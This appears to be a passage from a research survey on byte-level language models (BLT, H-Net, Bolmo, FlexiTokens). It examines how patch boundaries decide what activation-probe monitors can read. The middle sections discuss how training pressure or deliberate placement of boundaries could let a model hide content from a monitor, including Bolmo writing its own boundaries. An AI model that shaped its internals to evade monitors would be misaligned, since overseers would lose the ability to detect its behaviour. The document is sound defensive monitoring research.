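The revised paper narrows the explanation to cues that determine the type of the next byte, such as an equals sign or a dollar sign. After such a cue, BLT's entropy model assigns nearly all its probability to digits. Its entropy can therefore hardly exceed 3.32 bits, the value for ten equally likely digits, which is below the 3.36-bit threshold used for a 10% budget.

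On 915 further problems, the entropy model gave digits a median probability of 0.996 after "= $", and entropy patching covered none of these numbers at a 10% budget. After a plain "=", the median was 0.966 and coverage was 18.9%. When Vera Zúñiga replaced the equals sign with the word "is", keeping the sum the same, the median fell to 0.736 because a word could now follow as well, and coverage rose to 65.7%.

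A little arithmetic shows why this change has such a large effect. Suppose the uncertainty among digits is 3 bits and the uncertainty among other bytes is 4 bits. The total entropy is the uncertainty about the type plus the average uncertainty within the types. With a digit probability of 0.996 it is

0.04 + 0.996 × 3 + 0.004 × 4 = 3.04 bits,

which is below the threshold. With a digit probability of 0.736 it is

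0.83 + 0.736 × 3 + 0.264 × 4 = 4.10 bits,

which is well above it. The main network gets a step because the type of the next byte has become uncertain. The difficulty of the calculation has not changed.

The effect also depends on the budget. On the same problems, entropy patching covered 14% of the computed values when 10% of bytes started a patch, 56% at 15%, 89% at 20% and 97% at 25%. The released model, with its default threshold, therefore has only a small blind spot. But Pagnoni and colleagues used patches of six and eight bytes in their scaling experiments. These correspond to budgets of 17% and 12.5%, and coverage at 12.5% was 28%. A developer who wants to save computation would move towards this range, where many computed values get no step of the main network.

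Ordinary prose narrows the blind spot too. When a language model rewrote the solutions without equals signs, coverage at the 10% budget rose from 13.6% to 57.2%. Part of the increase occurs because prose uses more bytes per number, which leaves more boundaries for each. In a follow-up study, Vera Zúñiga cut the budget for prose until each number had as many boundaries available as in the original format, which removed 63% of the difference. Still, within the same prose texts and at the same 10% budget, entropy patching covered 75.5% of the numbers after a plain space and none of those after a dollar sign. The number of available boundaries cannot explain that contrast, although the numbers after dollar signs are all amounts of money and may differ in other ways.

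### What a step is worth

The follow-up also measured how much a boundary helps for different kinds of text. Vera Zúñiga inserted a random four-digit ticket number into each problem and repeated it later. He then compared BLT's total surprisal on a word or number with and without a boundary at its start, keeping the other boundaries at the 10% entropy layout. A positive number means the boundary made the text easier to predict.

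| What starts at the boundary | Bits saved |
|---|---|
| Computed result | 3.13 |
| Final answer | 1.93 |
| New word | 1.73 |
| Copied number | 1.21 |
| Repeated word | 0.59 |
| Random ticket number | −0.72 |
| Copy of the ticket number | −1.33 |

The random number has the highest surprisal a number can have, but no amount of computation could predict it, and an extra step of the main network makes the prediction slightly worse. A computed result is less uncertain than many word beginnings, yet its prediction improves the most with an extra step. Surprisal therefore combines difficulty that more computation can reduce with difficulty that it can't.

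The model must also be able to do the calculation. In generated records of running programs, BLT got only 20.5% of the computed values right even with its default boundaries. With a 10% budget, it got 9.7% right when a boundary was forced at every value, about the same as with entropy patching alone.

These differences barely show up in average prediction quality. At the same 10% budget, forcing a boundary at every computed result lowered bits per byte only from 0.867 to 0.857, but raised the share of correct results from 19.0% to 51.8%. A developer who chose boundaries by bits per byte alone could easily fail to notice that a rule makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

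The same experiments give some evidence about whether calculations bypass the main network. BLT usually gets the result wrong when the main network takes no step there, so the small networks do not simply do the calculation instead. But the model adapted to entropy boundaries got 32.9% of results right, while only 16% of results had a boundary at their first byte. At least 17% of results were therefore right without a main-network step of their own. An earlier step, for instance at one of the numbers being added, may have prepared them, or the decoder may have completed the sum. Vera Zúñiga measured accuracy and did not fit probes to the coarse vectors, so the experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities.

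High enrichment does not prevent the blind spot. On the maths text used for the models trained from scratch, entropy patching had the highest enrichment of the five rules in the follow-up (1.61, measured with the small entropy model's surprisal), but it covered only 0.7% of the computed results. A hand-written rule that puts boundaries after equals signs and a few other markers had an enrichment of 1.52 and covered all of them. A third rule, which looks up the last two bytes in a table of how likely the coming text is to be new, also covered all of them, with an enrichment of only 1.13. Finding out whether a certain kind of content gets a step therefore requires counting the boundaries at that content.

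This work has not produced a general replacement for entropy patching. In the original format, using the table of likely new text instead of entropy patching raised BLT's accuracy on the values by 42 percentage points, but in prose it lowered accuracy by 9 points. The table had mostly learned that new values follow "=" and "$". Vera Zúñiga withdrew the first version's broader claim that boundaries should go where text is new. None of his rules beat entropy patching at predicting whole words and numbers in more than one of six kinds of text, which ranged from maths to clinical case descriptions.

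All these figures come from one researcher, mostly from one model, and from a test that supplies the correct text up to each number. When the 1-billion-parameter BLT has to write a whole solution itself, it solves only about 2% of the problems, even after adaptation. The results are good evidence about where this model needs a step, but weaker evidence about how a more capable model would reason through a problem.

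The follow-up tests H-Net's public models on 3,547 computed results, at the patch rates they were trained for. In the one-stage model, every result had a boundary at its first byte or at the space before it. In the two-stage model, the outer stage almost always started a patch at the equals sign. H-Net uses a new main-network output from the byte after the boundary onwards, so a boundary at the space can help predict the first digit, while one at the first digit can help only with later digits. The one-stage model got 36.6% of the results right when a patch started at their first digit and 51.2% otherwise. This difference is consistent with the timing, but harder numbers may also be more likely to have a boundary at their first digit. About 27% of bytes started a patch in the one-stage model and 18% in the outer stage of the two-stage model, so the test does not show whether H-Net would skip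 results at a low patch rate.

### Languages, scripts and kinds of text

The amount of text each main-network step covers also varies with the language. The two-stage H-Nets average 5.8 bytes per vector on Chinese, which is only about two characters, and about 7 bytes on English, which is about seven characters.

Average patch length varies with content, even within one language and one model. The smaller SOMBRERO model averaged 6.0 bytes per patch on ARC, a set of school science questions in English, 5.0 on its German version, and 4.4 on TruthfulQA, an English test of common misconceptions. In BLT, repeated passages also lengthen the patches. An average measured on one kind of text would therefore be a poor estimate for another.

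Some scripts also make it impossible for a boundary predictor to choose certain boundaries in time. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, examined Brahmic scripts, a family that includes those used for Hindi, Bengali and Thai. In these scripts, a written character often consists of a letter and one or more marks, each with its own Unicode number. UTF-8 stores each of these letters and marks in three bytes, with the bits arranged as

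1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx,

where each x is a bit of the Unicode number. The first byte holds only the four highest bits, which are the same for a whole script.

In Hindi, for example, the vowel sign "i" (UTF-8 bytes E0 A4 BF in hexadecimal) continues the current written character, while the letter "ma" (E0 A4 AE) starts a new one. A predictor that should start a patch at every new written character must therefore start one at "ma" but not at the vowel sign. If it has processed only the first of the three bytes, it must make the same decision in both cases, whatever its training. H-Net's router has this limitation because it decides whether a patch starts at a byte as soon as the encoder has processed that byte. BLT's entropy model has to decide even earlier, before processing the first byte.

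Kim trained small boundary predictors, which use the same cosine comparison as H-Net's router, to detect the start of each written character in 17 languages. When the predictors could use one byte of the next letter or mark, their error, averaged over missed and false boundaries, was 8.76%. It fell to 0.06% with an encoding that stores these letters and marks in two bytes and puts the more informative byte first. Reversing the two bytes raised the error to 8.62%, so the improvement came from the byte order, not the shorter encoding.

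A model can avoid the problem by using different boundaries, but those may make the coarse stream harder to read. Bwen-8B, a byte-level conversion of the token model Qwen3-8B, learned its boundaries from that model's tokenizer. In each of 18 languages that the tokenizer splits especially finely, Bwen-8B kept at least 97% of the tokenizer's boundaries. On Kim's 17 languages, the tokenizer's boundaries produce 6.1 times as many patches per letter or mark as in English. English has one patch for about 4.8 letters, so these languages have almost 1.3 patches per letter or mark, and many patches must begin partway through a letter or mark. When Kim removed all boundaries inside written characters, the ratio to English fell to 2.25.

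Text in these languages thus gets more main-network steps for the same amount of writing, but many of the steps process only fragments of a letter. A probe trained on English patches, which are often whole words, would have to recognise the same property in vectors for much smaller pieces of text. Kim did not test any probes, so it is unknown how much accuracy a probe would lose.

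## Whether the model controls its boundaries

H-Net starts a patch wherever its trained router gives a high enough score, so the model seems to decide what reaches its main network, and therefore a monitor there. "Decide" could mean three things here, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Training, text and intent

A model controls its boundaries through training if updates to its weights change where boundaries fall on the same text. H-Net has this control because Hwang and colleagues train its router together with the rest of the model. BLT's boundaries come from a separate entropy model that stays fixed while BLT trains, so BLT lacks this control.

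A model has control through text if the bytes it writes change where its later boundaries fall. Both models have this control, and the effect can be large. When Vera Zúñiga replaced equals signs with the word "is", many more computed results got a boundary. A BLT model that habitually writes "is" would therefore run its main network for more steps at results than one that writes "=". Fine-tuning can change such habits, so it can move the boundaries in text that BLT writes, but not in text it is given. An auditor can see the habit in the text, though, and can reconstruct the boundaries from that text.

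Deliberate control would mean that the model places boundaries to affect what a monitor receives. The papers on BLT, H-Net and related models measure prediction, speed and benchmark scores. They don't put a monitor on the coarse stream, so they give no evidence of deliberate control.

H-Net's layout would also make it difficult for the model to control its boundaries to avoid a monitor. The router works on the encoder's output and gets no direct input from the main network. If the main network computed a plan to avoid a monitor, the plan could affect the router only through the bytes the model writes. Otherwise, the encoder's four layers would have to detect the situation themselves.

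Researchers could test for deliberate control by placing the same passage after two notices, one saying that a monitor reads the model's internal vectors and one about something unrelated. Any change in the earlier text can move the passage's boundaries, so the shift between these two notices would have to be larger than the shifts between several unrelated notices. It would also have to make a probe worse at finding the content it is meant to detect. If the shift disappeared when the notice said that the monitor reads only the finished text, the case for deliberate control would be fairly strong.

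### The worry without intent

Training could make the coarse stream less informative without any plan on the model's part. The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The boundaries depend on trained weights.
2. Some training pressure rewards leaving content out of the coarse stream.
3. The model can still produce the output through the byte-level path.
4. The monitor reads only coarse vectors.

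If all four hold, training can produce a model that behaves as before while the monitor finds less.

Boundaries depend on the model's trained weights in H-Net but not in BLT, though the argument hardly depends on this difference. Training can change what a BLT patch vector contains without moving a boundary, and removing a boundary from H-Net need not remove any content, because the encoder may carry a detail along to the next boundary. Whether anything in training rewards leaving content out matters more.

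### Boundaries trained by reinforcement learning

*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) makes the reward for a boundary explicit. It treats each boundary as an action and trains the policy, the component that chooses boundaries, by trial and error.

The policy computes a score for each byte from the encoder's vector Xᵢ and from its own last seven decisions:

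lᵢ = W₀Xᵢ + aᵢ₋₁W₁Xᵢ + … + aᵢ₋₇W₇Xᵢ.

Here aᵢ₋₁ is 1 if there is a boundary at the previous byte and 0 if not, and the W's are learned. After some rescaling, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability, and during training the model places a boundary with that probability. Because the score includes earlier decisions, the policy could learn strided patching if that gave the best predictions, for instance by starting a patch whenever none of the last three bytes had a boundary.

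H-Net's straight-through estimator calculates gradients as if a yes-or-no boundary could change smoothly. Dauncey and Wattenhofer instead use a score function estimator, which learns from the results of the boundaries that the policy actually drew. If a is a set of boundaries, π the policy, x the text so far and y the bytes to predict, the gradient is

∇E[log p(y | a, x)] = E[∇log p(y | a, x) + log p(y | a, x) × ∇log π(a | x)].

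The first term is ordinary training with the boundaries held fixed. The second makes boundary decisions more likely when good predictions follow them. With enough data and computation, this method leads to a locally optimal policy, which straight-through estimators don't guarantee. But its estimates are noisy, because a passage may be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to its boundaries.

Dauncey and Wattenhofer reduce the noise in three ways. One is to add a simple predictor that works directly on the encoder's vectors, and to reward the policy only for how much the full model improves on it. If the full model gives the next byte a probability of 0.5 and the simple predictor gives it 0.125, the reward is ln(0.5 / 0.125) = 1.39 nats. If both give 0.9, the reward is zero.

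They also discount later rewards by 1% per byte, so a byte 100 positions further on counts for only about 37% as much. If the next three rewards are 1.39, 0 and 0.5, they add up to

1.39 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1.88.

Finally, they subtract the average of this sum at the same position in the other texts of the training batch. If that average is 1.2, the decision gets a positive value of 0.68 and becomes more likely, while an average of 2.5 makes it less likely.

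The main comparison used models with 147 million parameters and a target of five bytes per patch. Scores are in bits per byte on held-out web text, with a standard error of 0.003.

| How the model places boundaries | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Method of Nawrot and colleagues | 1.372 |
| H-Net's method | 1.386 |
| Boundaries of an ordinary tokenizer | 1.299 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.297 |
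| Reinforcement learning, ignoring earlier decisions | 1.280 |

On Python code, with 90 million parameters, reinforcement learning scored 0.568 and H-Net's method 0.769.

The comparison with H-Net is less convincing than it looks from the numbers. Dauncey and Wattenhofer used small transformers as encoder and decoder, while Hwang and colleagues had found that Mamba-2 layers work much better in those roles. H-Net's method also did slightly worse than evenly spaced boundaries, which conflicts with the much larger experiments of Neitemeier and colleagues, where a boundary at every fifth byte did far worse than H-Net. The results still show that a policy can learn useful boundaries from prediction alone. The policy placed most of them at spaces and line breaks, and their placement stabilized after about a tenth of the training run.

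### What ordinary training leaves out

The model gets no reward for leaving content out. Dauncey and Wattenhofer state that, without a limit on the number of boundaries, the model would start a patch at every byte. They don't give figures for such a run, but this result would be expected if more steps of the main network usually help prediction. To limit the number of boundaries, they add a loss that lowers all scores equally when the average boundary probability is above one fifth and raises them equally when it is below. H-Net's ratio loss has the same purpose.

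The opposite failure occurs when the pressure to compress is too strong. In *FLEXITOKENS*, Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar (2025) first tried adding a loss equal to the share of bytes that start a patch. This loss dominated training and quickly fell to zero, leaving no boundaries. So next-byte prediction generally favours more boundaries, and the compression target reduces their number.

There are exceptions at single bytes. An extra boundary before Vera Zúñiga's random ticket numbers made BLT's predictions slightly worse, perhaps partly because BLT had not trained with boundaries there. A model with a limited number of steps also has to leave some bytes without a step. In Dauncey and Wattenhofer's code model, the policy learned to use few steps on the Apache License, a legal notice repeated throughout the training data, which the small networks could presumably predict without much help.

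This kind of omission depends on how predictable the text is, regardless of its subject. It isn't designed to evade a monitor, but it can still leave out information the monitor needs.

Stronger compression can also weaken the model's own abilities, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. Owodunni and colleagues trained versions with targets of 3 and 10 bytes per patch in English and proportionally longer patches in other languages. With the longer patches, accuracy at classifying sentences by topic fell from 72.6% to 53.8%, averaged over six languages. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell only from 66.3% to 65.2%.

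Training the model against a monitor would create a different pressure, because the monitor can stop raising alarms even though the behaviour it was meant to find continues. Keeping the monitor's scores out of training avoids creating that pressure directly.

Next-byte prediction might do little to counter it, because models with quite different boundaries can predict equally well. Owodunni and colleagues trained H-Nets with two boundary losses, H-Net's original and one of their own. Both versions averaged 0.89 bits per byte over six languages, but the average patch was 5.64 bytes long with the original loss and 6.30 with the new one, which means about a tenth fewer boundaries. Any additional training pressure could presumably shift boundaries by a similar amount without making prediction worse.

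### Producing the output without the coarse stream

The argument also assumes that a model can manage without the content missing from its coarse stream. Its small networks can do some of the computation, but the comparison with MambaByte suggests that they are much weaker alone. The byte-level path might be enough for a short calculation or a familiar judgement, but it is less likely to be enough for a plan that depends on most of a long document.

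In Hwang and colleagues' H-Net, the encoder both preserves fine detail for the decoder and compresses the text for the main network. A model could in principle learn to separate these functions by encoding some details that only the decoder uses, but in H-Net those details would have to fade before the next boundary.

A model can write several bytes after one main-network step without bypassing the coarse stream. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 373-million-parameter model that can write several bytes at once. An ordinary output component supplies the next byte. A second component with two transformer layers proposes the bytes after it, and the model accepts them from left to right until one has a probability below 0.9. On five tasks, it accepted 46% to 52% of the proposals.

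The component that makes the proposals gets only patch vectors, taken from before and after the main network and copied to each byte position. It does not get the encoder's output for individual bytes, so a monitor of the coarse stream could in principle read everything it uses. The ordinary output component still has a byte-level path, so the design reduces how much information bypasses the coarse stream for only some bytes.

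The last premise, that the monitor reads only coarse vectors, is the operator's choice. A monitor can also read the finished text, which takes little compute, or the decoder's input, which takes more. Even then, it could miss something that the decoder computes afterwards and that never appears clearly in the text.

### How boundaries move in fine-tuning

Most deployed models undergo further training after pretraining, on instructions or a specialised task. If patch boundaries move during this training, a probe fitted earlier may receive different vectors for the same text.

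FlexiTokens, Owodunni and colleagues' 2025 model, is meant to let them move. Its developers argue that a fixed compression rate cuts text from a new field or language into too many pieces. They replaced the fixed target with a permitted range. If a text of N bytes has k boundaries, the loss is

L = max(k/N − α, 0) + max(β − k/N, 0).

For English, α is 0.333 and β is 0.264 in the standard version, so patches can average anywhere between 3 and 3.8 bytes without penalty. For a text of 1,000 bytes, the loss is zero with 300 boundaries, 0.017 with 350, and 0.014 with 250. The loss never restricts which bytes the boundaries fall on.

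Owodunni and colleagues fine-tuned 126-million-parameter models separately for each language and task. The table gives average patch lengths in bytes for three of the tasks. For the models with a fixed target, the target was 3 bytes in English and 7.7 in Hindi, where most characters take 3 bytes.

| Task | English, fixed target | English, range | Hindi, fixed target | Hindi, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
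| Classify a sentence by topic | 3.04 | 3.34 | 6.59 | 8.36 |
| Find names in a text | 3.05 | 3.42 | 8.74 | 8.76 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 3.13 | 3.56 | 9.85 | 10.06 |

Average patch length differs little between tasks in English but much more in Hindi, despite the fixed target. An operator could therefore be quite wrong to assume that a fixed target keeps patches the same length after fine-tuning.

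Owodunni and colleagues take the changes in patch length as evidence that the boundaries adapt to the task. Such adaptation is plausible, and they also show an example in which medical terms are less fragmented after fine-tuning. But each task has its own texts, and patch length varies with the text even when the router stays the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the original and fine-tuned routers on the same texts and count the boundaries that moved.

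The 2026 multi-byte model keeps the permitted range for average patch size, set at 3 to 3.8 bytes. For instruction fine-tuning, Owodunni and colleagues changed only the learning rate, the batch size and the weight on multi-byte prediction, so the boundary loss apparently stayed on at its pretraining weight of 10. That would limit how far the average could drift, but individual boundaries could still move while the average stayed in range. The paper reports speed and task performance after fine-tuning, but not how many boundaries moved.

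### A model that writes its own boundaries

The Bolmo model writes patch boundaries as part of its output. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a token model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model. They kept Olmo 3's layers as the main network and added a small encoder, router and decoder. The router learned to imitate the tokenizer's boundaries, some of which depend on letters that come later.

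Bolmo's router uses one byte of lookahead. It compares the encoder's vectors at the current byte and the next one, using the same cosine formula as H-Net. In a prompt, all the bytes are already available, and the router matches more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. The coarse stream receives the encoder's vector from the last byte of each patch, so the vector can contain information about the whole patch. H-Net instead uses the vector from the first byte.

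Bolmo's router needs the next byte, which does not yet exist during generation, so the router cannot be used then. Instead, with each byte it writes, Bolmo also chooses whether to end the patch there. Its output layer does this by selecting from 512 symbols, which are the 256 possible bytes, each with or without a boundary after it.

This gives the main network a much more direct influence on boundaries than it has in H-Net. Bolmo's output layer works on the decoder's vectors, which include the main network's results. If a model like this placed boundaries to avoid a monitor, it could do so without changing its visible text. There is no evidence that Bolmo does this, and an ordinary token model also determines how its text is divided, since it can usually produce the same string from different tokens.

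When an auditor feeds a finished answer back into Bolmo, the router places the boundaries, and they may differ from the ones the output layer set when the model wrote the answer. The auditor could then be examining coarse vectors that never occurred during generation. Storing the boundaries along with the answer would avoid this.

Minixhofer and colleagues chose not to train their lookahead router's boundaries through next-byte prediction, the method H-Net uses, because the boundary scores could leak the next byte. H-Net uses its router's scores to blend the vectors that go to the decoder. A 16-bit score can hold all 8 bits of the next byte, so a router that had already seen that byte could learn to encode it in the score. A yes-or-no boundary can leak only one bit. Dauncey and Wattenhofer had the same concern about their tokenizer baseline, because a boundary after "token" reveals that the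 next letter is not the "s" of "tokens", so they moved each boundary signal one byte later. Neither paper shows a model exploiting such a leak.

The supervised router still does not match its training target exactly. To make faster models, Minixhofer and colleagues removed some of the tokenizer's boundaries from the target until patches reached a chosen average length, but the trained models did not match that average. No gradient from next-byte prediction passes through the boundary decisions, but the router shares the encoder with the rest of the model, so updates that help prediction can change the router's input. Minixhofer and colleagues conclude that the model trades off boundary accuracy against prediction.

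The table compares the models after their boundary components have been trained.

| Model | Boundaries in a prompt | Boundaries while writing | Can further training move them in a given prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | Separate entropy model | The same entropy model | No |
| H-Net | Router on the encoder's output | The same router | Yes |
| FlexiTokens | Router on the encoder's output | The same router | Yes, with no penalty inside the range |
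| Bolmo | Router with one byte of lookahead | Output layer | Yes, but supervision pulls them towards the target |

### What developers can hold fixed

Developers who want a stable coarse stream can freeze the router and the encoder after pretraining. The model can still change a lot with both frozen. Minixhofer and colleagues added the weight changes from Olmo 3's instruction training to Bolmo's main network, leaving Bolmo's encoder, router and decoder as they were. Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3. The boundaries in any given prompt must have stayed the same, but those in text Bolmo generates could still change because they depend on the main network. Transferring weight changes this way generally works, and works better for larger models, but it sometimes fails.

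Freezing the router could hurt performance if the model then moves to a new language or field that the old boundaries fit poorly. FlexiTokens was designed for that situation but includes no comparison with a frozen router, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Boundaries can also come from a component outside the main model, as in BLT, and that component can be learned. *Dynamic Tokenization via Reinforcement Patching* (2026) describes such a boundary policy for time series. During training, the policy proposes several ways to divide each series and is rewarded based on the main model's prediction error. Developers can then freeze the policy, use it with a different main model, and set a new patch length by keeping only the highest-scoring boundaries. In the main experiments, the policy uses the whole series at once. To generate text, a model would need a version that uses only earlier bytes,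 which the method also allows.

Supervision lets developers choose the boundary rule while keeping the router inside the model. Minixhofer and colleagues tried targets based on token entropy or surprisal, which they calculated with a separate 370-million-parameter model needed only during training. SOMBRERO's steering loss is a gentler version of the same idea. Developers could also train a router to start patches where a monitor needs them, such as after every equals sign. Bolmo missed its compression targets, which is a reason to keep checking the result. Developers can do this by running the router on a fixed set of texts after every round of training and counting the boundaries that have moved.

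That count would not detect a change in what the vectors contain. Freezing both the router and the encoder keeps the vectors for a given prompt constant at the input to the main network. A probe several layers further in would still need retesting after the main network is retrained.

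## Whether fixed patches give a more dependable monitoring point

With strided patching, an operator always knows where the boundaries are. But a dependable monitoring point should pass more tests than that:

- **Maximum gap:** there is a known limit on the number of bytes between one reading and the next.
- **Consistency:** the same content gives similar vectors wherever it appears.
- **Stability:** the boundaries stay where they are when developers retrain the model.
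- **Resistance:** nobody can weaken the readings by choosing the input.
- **Coverage:** nothing that affects the output can bypass the reading point.

A reading is a probe's score for one new coarse vector. In the table, "measured" results come from trained models, including boundaries that researchers printed for sample texts, and "inferred" results follow from the design.

| Test | Strided | Space-based | Entropy-based | Learned |
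|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |
| Consistency of splits | k possible splits per phrase (inferred) | Same split for most words (inferred) | Varies with earlier text (measured) | Varies with context (measured) |
| Stability of boundaries | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if the entropy model and threshold stay the same (inferred) | No (measured) |
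| Resistance | Gap is safe, split is not (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (measured) | No (measured) |
| Coverage | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The second row is about splits because nobody seems to have measured how similar the coarse vectors are under any of these rules.

### How long a monitor waits for a reading

With a stride of six, the monitor gets a reading every six bytes. For comparison, suppose a patch starts at each byte with a probability of one in six, independently of all the other bytes. Patches still average six bytes, but the share of gaps longer than 18 bytes is

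(5/6)¹⁸ = 0.038, or 3.8%.

These long gaps average 24 bytes, four times the overall average, so they contain about 15% of the text. A text of 9,000 bytes would have about 56 of them, and the longest would typically be a little over 40 bytes.

Real boundaries are not independent, as Neitemeier and colleagues found with two statistical checks. One check counts runs, which are unbroken series of boundaries or of non-boundaries. Independent boundaries at a rate of one in five would give 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 runs per byte, while a boundary at every fifth byte gives 0.40. H-Net also has more runs than chance would produce, so its boundaries fall next to each other less often. (The paper describes a positive score on this check as a sign of fewer runs, but its formula gives the opposite.)

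The other check tracks how far the number of boundaries in a text runs ahead of or behind the number expected from the average rate. The range of this difference was 1.6 for strided patches and 98.6 for H-Net. Independent boundaries would give about 64 on texts of the stated length, so H-Net's boundaries apparently form longer dense and sparse stretches than chance would produce. Long gaps are more likely in the sparse stretches, but the paper doesn't report how often gaps of each length occur, so the 3.8% is only a benchmark.

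Regular readings can also come at unhelpful moments. A fixed stride of six bytes would put a boundary at the first byte of only about one in six computed results. In Vera Zúñiga's arithmetic test, BLT's default entropy threshold put a boundary there for 79% of results.

Under every patching rule, the last bytes of a text don't reach the coarse stream until their patch closes. With a fixed stride of k, an open patch holds at most k − 1 bytes. An operator checking a finished text could close the last patch by adding a few filler bytes to the end of a copy and running the model on it.

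### The same words in different patches

With a stride of four, "do not delete" splits into "do n", "ot d", "elet" and "e". One extra space in front changes the patches to " do ", "not ", "dele" and "te". Pagnoni and colleagues list this inconsistency among the main drawbacks of strided patching. Even a single byte added on the first page shifts every later patch in the document.

Other scripts have the same problem. A stride of six fits Chinese text at first, since each patch holds two three-byte characters. A single space or digit then shifts the pattern, so later patches start or end partway through a character.

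However, a stride of k bytes can split a phrase in only k ways. Developers could therefore train the probe on copies of each example with zero to k − 1 filler bytes in front, so that it learns every possible split. They can't do this as thoroughly for entropy-based or learned patches, where the split depends on the earlier text in too many ways to list briefly.

Tests on token models give some idea of how much an unusual split matters. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models received familiar text split into tokens in ways they had not seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance with random splits and 90.8% with one token per character. Performance fell as the splits moved further from the usual one, and most of the robustness came from instruction tuning.

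A possible reason is that the models reassemble split words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes how attention in the early layers gathers the characters of a word and rebuilds a representation of the whole word. If the main network of a strided model learns to do the same, probing would be easier several layers in than at the input. Recovery may work better in some languages than in others, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness differs between languages.

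CANINE, a model with fixed patches, reads text as characters and shortens the sequence with strided convolutions, which combine characters at fixed intervals. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares it with three subword models at judging sentence similarity. When random characters were substituted, CANINE kept 70% of its performance and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. A substitution leaves strided boundaries in place, but it can make a tokenizer split the surrounding word differently.

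Removing whole words is a harder test for strides because it shifts all the later text. CANINE still did about as well as the other three models, and all four kept 85% to 90%. A strided model that generates text might cope less well, because CANINE has a local layer that connects neighbouring characters before the sequence is shortened, and it can use later text as well as earlier text.

Hwang and colleagues tested a strided version of H-Net on corrupted HellaSwag questions. Dropping or repeating characters shifts nearly all of the strided version's later boundaries relative to the words. With dropped characters, the strided version and the version with boundaries at spaces both scored 31.2%, and the version with learned boundaries scored 31.1%. With repeated characters, the strided version scored 29.6%, the space-based version 29.4% and the learned version 29.9%. Strides did no extra damage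 in these tests, but all the scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that a difference could easily have stayed hidden.

All of these experiments measure task performance, but a model can still give the right answer when its vectors at a given position have changed enough to make a probe inaccurate. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) notes that little earlier work had examined how different splits affect internal representations.

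*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) provides a measure that would work for coarse vectors too. It scales two vectors h and h′ to length 1 and takes the distance between them:

d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h′/‖h′‖ ‖.

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For strided patching, researchers could place the same phrase at each of the k offsets and compare its vectors just after the phrase ends. If those distances were much smaller than the distances between different phrases, the offset would probably have little effect on a probe.

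### Turning many readings into one decision

A monitor usually has to combine its scores across positions to determine whether to raise an alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options: the mean score, the highest score, the score at the last position, or the highest mean over any window of T consecutive positions.

The choice can matter a great deal. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares several options by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

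| Positions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Highest value over all tokens | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Moving the probe to a different component of the same layer changed the result by at most 0.004, far less than changing its position in the text.

Reading at the last position isn't always best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) finds that this works best for detecting environmental content, but that taking the highest values works best for social and governance content. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows probe scores as a model reasons and finds that the mean and maximum are stable, while the last-token score is not.

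A probe also tends to work best at the kind of position it was fitted to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took a probe fitted at the last token, applied it to every token, and used the highest score. This lowered AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. The paper notes that a probe fitted to all positions might have done better.

These results come from token models, but they suggest a weakness of strided patching. Under the space rule, a patch usually ends where a word ends, so a probe usually reads at a similar kind of position. Under strided patching, it may read after "do n" in one text and after "not " in another. Fitting the probe to all the offsets should help, but a simple probe would then have more to learn.

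Some probes rely heavily on individual words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows examples in which most of the tested probes wrongly flagged harmless text, such as a discussion of game strategy, because of a few striking words. Such a probe could be especially sensitive to patch splits, since it might detect "delete" in one patch but miss it when it is split between "t de" and "lete".

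For averages, however, strides have an advantage, because every patch covers the same amount of text. Suppose half of an 80-byte text is harmful, and a probe gives each harmful patch a score of 0.9 and each harmless one 0.1. With a stride of four, each half has ten patches and the mean is 0.5. If the harmful half is easy to predict, entropy patching might give it only two patches and the other half 18. The mean is then

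(2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.18,

and the monitor might not raise an alarm. Weighting each score by the length of its patch would bring the mean back to 0.5, so an operator can get this advantage without strides.

The same applies to smoothing over time. The probes in *Segment-Level Coherence* use a running score that combines 10% of the newest reading with 90% of the previous score. A reading loses half its influence after about 6.6 more readings. With a stride of four, this is always about 26 bytes, but with entropy patching it could be 26 bytes in one passage and several hundred in another. The operator could again adjust the weights to the patch lengths.

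### When developers retrain the model

Retraining can move learned boundaries unless developers freeze the router and encoder. H-Net's boundaries, for example, have differed between training runs. The one-stage model that Hwang and colleagues trained puts most boundaries at spaces, while the H-Net that Neitemeier and colleagues trained tended to put them one byte later, at the first letter of each word. With that shift, the coarse vector includes the first letter, and the main network's new output arrives only in time to help predict the second. A probe fitted to one model's boundaries would read at a different kind of position in the other.

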